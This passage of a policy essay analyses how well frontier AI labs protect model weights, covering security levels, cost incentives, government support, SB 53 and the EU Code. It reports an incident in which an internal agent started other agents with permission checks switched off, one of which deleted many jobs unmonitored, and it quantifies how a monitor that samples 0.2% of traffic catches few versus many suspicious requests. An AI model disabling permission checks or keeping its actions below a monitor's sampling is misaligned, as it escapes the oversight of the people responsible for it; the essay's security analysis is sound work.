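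The table leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which nobody can verify anybody else's security. Anthropic says it might pause in that case too, but it hasn't promised to.

Other parts of the policy are stronger than before. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public list of dated goals. In October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. But it describes such goals as public targets, not firm commitments, and says it can't assure any particular level of protection against future attackers.

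A promise to stop "most attackers" is also hard to check. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about an earlier version of the policy, argues that Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights from their own data centres without much difficulty, though at great risk to their business. If so, Anthropic wasn't protected against all the corporate spies it had promised to stop. The argument depends partly on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders, which outsiders can't settle.

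### Outside estimates

Jeffrey Ladish guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and worked on security at Anthropic until 2022. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might be doing some of SL4, and some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

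These are informed guesses by different people, and no lab has published an audit against RAND's scale. Taken at face value, they suggest labs have gained less than one level in about two years. Over the same period, AI has given small groups some of the skills of larger ones. If a lab reaches SL3 just as criminal gangs reach OC4, it will be no safer than before.

### Who pays and who suffers

Nevo gives two reasons why companies buy too little security. First, they bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state plants a back door in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't.

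A rough example shows how large the first problem could be. Suppose strong security costs a lab $4 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 2%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The lab then saves, on average,

(0.20 − 0.02) × $5 billion = $0.9 billion a year,

which is much less than it spends. For society as a whole, including the lab, the saving is

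(0.20 − 0.02) × $105 billion = $18.9 billion a year,

which is nearly five times the cost. All the figures are invented. A lab would want to buy the security for its own sake only if it bore at least $22 billion of the harm from each theft.

Ladish thought labs' own incentives might get them to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that he wasn't confident in the figure. If research slowed in proportion, the lab would do eight months' work in a year, and a lab two months ahead of its closest rival would lose its lead in six months. *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, puts Chinese developers further behind, by seven to eight months. At the same rate, they would catch up in a little under two years, whereas a single successful theft could let them catch up at once.

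A government worried about China might think the security worth its price while a lab worried about its American rivals did not. If only one lab paid for it, that would also do little to stop thieves from getting a model like that lab's. If three labs have similar models and each has a 20% chance of being robbed in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 49%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 2%, the chance falls only to 37%, and a determined thief would try harder at the other two. If all three cut their risk to 2%, the chance falls to 6%.

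These figures support Anthropic's argument that one lab can't solve the problem alone. But if every lab waits for the others, none of them will act. Promises to act if other labs do could still work if somebody could verify that each lab was keeping its promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and labs have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret.

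### What strong security costs

Nobody has published a measured cost for SL5, although Anthropic has begun measuring part of it. In February it proposed a small-scale version of its research environment under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks and physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May the company postponed the first phase to September so that staff could improve ordinary security sooner. That was probably sensible, since Anthropic doesn't yet claim to stop all insiders, but it shows how easily preparation for a distant threat can be postponed for more urgent work.

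By October, Anthropic had built test environments and was running work in them to see how much productivity it would lose, but it gave no figure. It had not concentrated on physical protection. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Thiergart thinks the usual government security methods would be too burdensome because clearances take too long, strictly compartmentalising information would slow research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

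Labs also limit cheaper protections, such as monitoring their own AI agents. In one case described in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring those agents, so Anthropic found out from the missing jobs.

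An AI monitor checks only 0.2% of some of Anthropic's internal traffic. If it chooses requests at random, it has an 86% chance of checking at least one when an agent makes 1,000 suspicious requests, but only a 2% chance when the agent makes ten. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have complete records of its critical AI development and to use AI to analyse them.

### Help from governments

Governments could make this security cheaper by doing things that companies can't. Employment law limits what an American company may ask a job applicant. Nevo suggests that federal agencies design a faster screening process for AI staff, with changes to the law where necessary, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to offer labs voluntary help in detecting threats. Ladish adds that private testers aren't allowed to recruit spies or compromise a lab's suppliers, while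 government testers could.

Vetting AI researchers could create a new weakness, because a foreign spy who stole the records could use the researchers' secrets to choose whom to blackmail. Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including what applicants for security clearances had disclosed about their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

Several labs could share the cost of secure data centres like those Nevo proposes. Sharing would also keep any one lab from falling behind because it paid alone. But one successful attack could then expose several companies' models. Ladish favours a partnership between government and industry, and worries about a government gaining exclusive control of such powerful technology. Rosen and Covino suggest starting with a small secure site that runs finished models, to find out what the measures cost.

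Thiergart proposes giving cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to labs that reach a given security level. This could work well because labs badly want to build quickly, but somebody would have to check that they had reached the level.

Courts could instead make labs pay for the harm that follows a theft. In the example above, strong security would pay for itself only if courts charged a lab about $17 billion per theft, on top of the $5 billion it loses anyway. If victims could trace only half of thefts to the lab, the charge for each traced theft would have to be about $34 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a lab that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to care whether the damage is $50 billion or $500 billion. Liability therefore works least well for the worst thefts, especially those by a state that never reveals what it took.

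### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to follow what they publish. Singling out unreleased models makes sense because labs use their best models internally first. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

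But the law sets no minimum level of security. A developer that promises little can keep its promise cheaply, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a government that quietly copied a model might never trigger that duty. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition for new legislation that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

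The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop and adopt measures that meet this goal. They must include at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, but the Code doesn't explicitly require them to stop states. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from those it claims to stop. The Code may require more, depending on whether a regulator would accept this exclusion.

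The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on how well a lab must protect its weights under either law.

### How quickly stolen weights lose value

The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if anyone can already download a more capable one. Opponents of expensive security would extend this reasoning to models that are only slightly ahead. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a thief gains that much time at most. By waiting, a state would avoid the effort of theft and the risk of getting caught. Spending tens of billions of dollars to protect a six-month lead looks like poor value, especially if the security slows research enough to lose the lead anyway.

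Competitors can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training their own on its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models. Anthropic makes imitation harder by shortening and rewriting some of the reasoning that Claude shows to users, but describes these defences as "not yet highly robust". The blogger who summarised the August report thinks one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If that opinion, which is not a test result, is right, guarding Mythos 5's weights achieves little.

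This is a good argument against buying SL5 for every model a lab sells, but it becomes weaker if labs manage to stop imitation. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and protects its models' reasoning better, because attackers will have fewer alternatives. Imitators also can't learn from the answers of a model that nobody outside the lab can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has trained such a model, an exploratory one it didn't intend to release.

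### A model that can do research

The argument from lost value assumes that others soon catch up. That may stop being true once a lab has a model that can automate AI research, because the lab can use it to build the next one faster. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the lab doubles its rate of progress, roughly the threshold in Anthropic's policy. After a year the lab has made two years' worth of ordinary progress and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months to 18. A rival that stole the model at the start, and had enough chips to use it, could have kept level.

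Sabotage would matter more as well. Thiergart argues that even if China caught up or moved slightly ahead, each side would have a strong reason to damage the other's research at this stage. A delay of a few weeks might decide who led from then on. An open-weight model of similar quality would not help a lab whose computers had been wrecked.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend SL4 for a model that could automate research. One commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what an AI lab must do to succeed at safety, argues that this would be too little, because SL4 protects only against a state's routine operations and such a model would be a state's top priority.

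The reply holds only if automated research speeds up progress, which nobody has yet shown at this scale. If chip shortages or slow experiments hold progress back, the gap would grow less and stolen weights would still lose value fairly quickly. But a lab that waits to find out will start too late on the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare, so Nevo, like the SL5 Task Force, wants that work to start now.

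Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its deadline for a broad improvement in ordinary security is July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks, a central part of SL5, would be feasible within one to two years.
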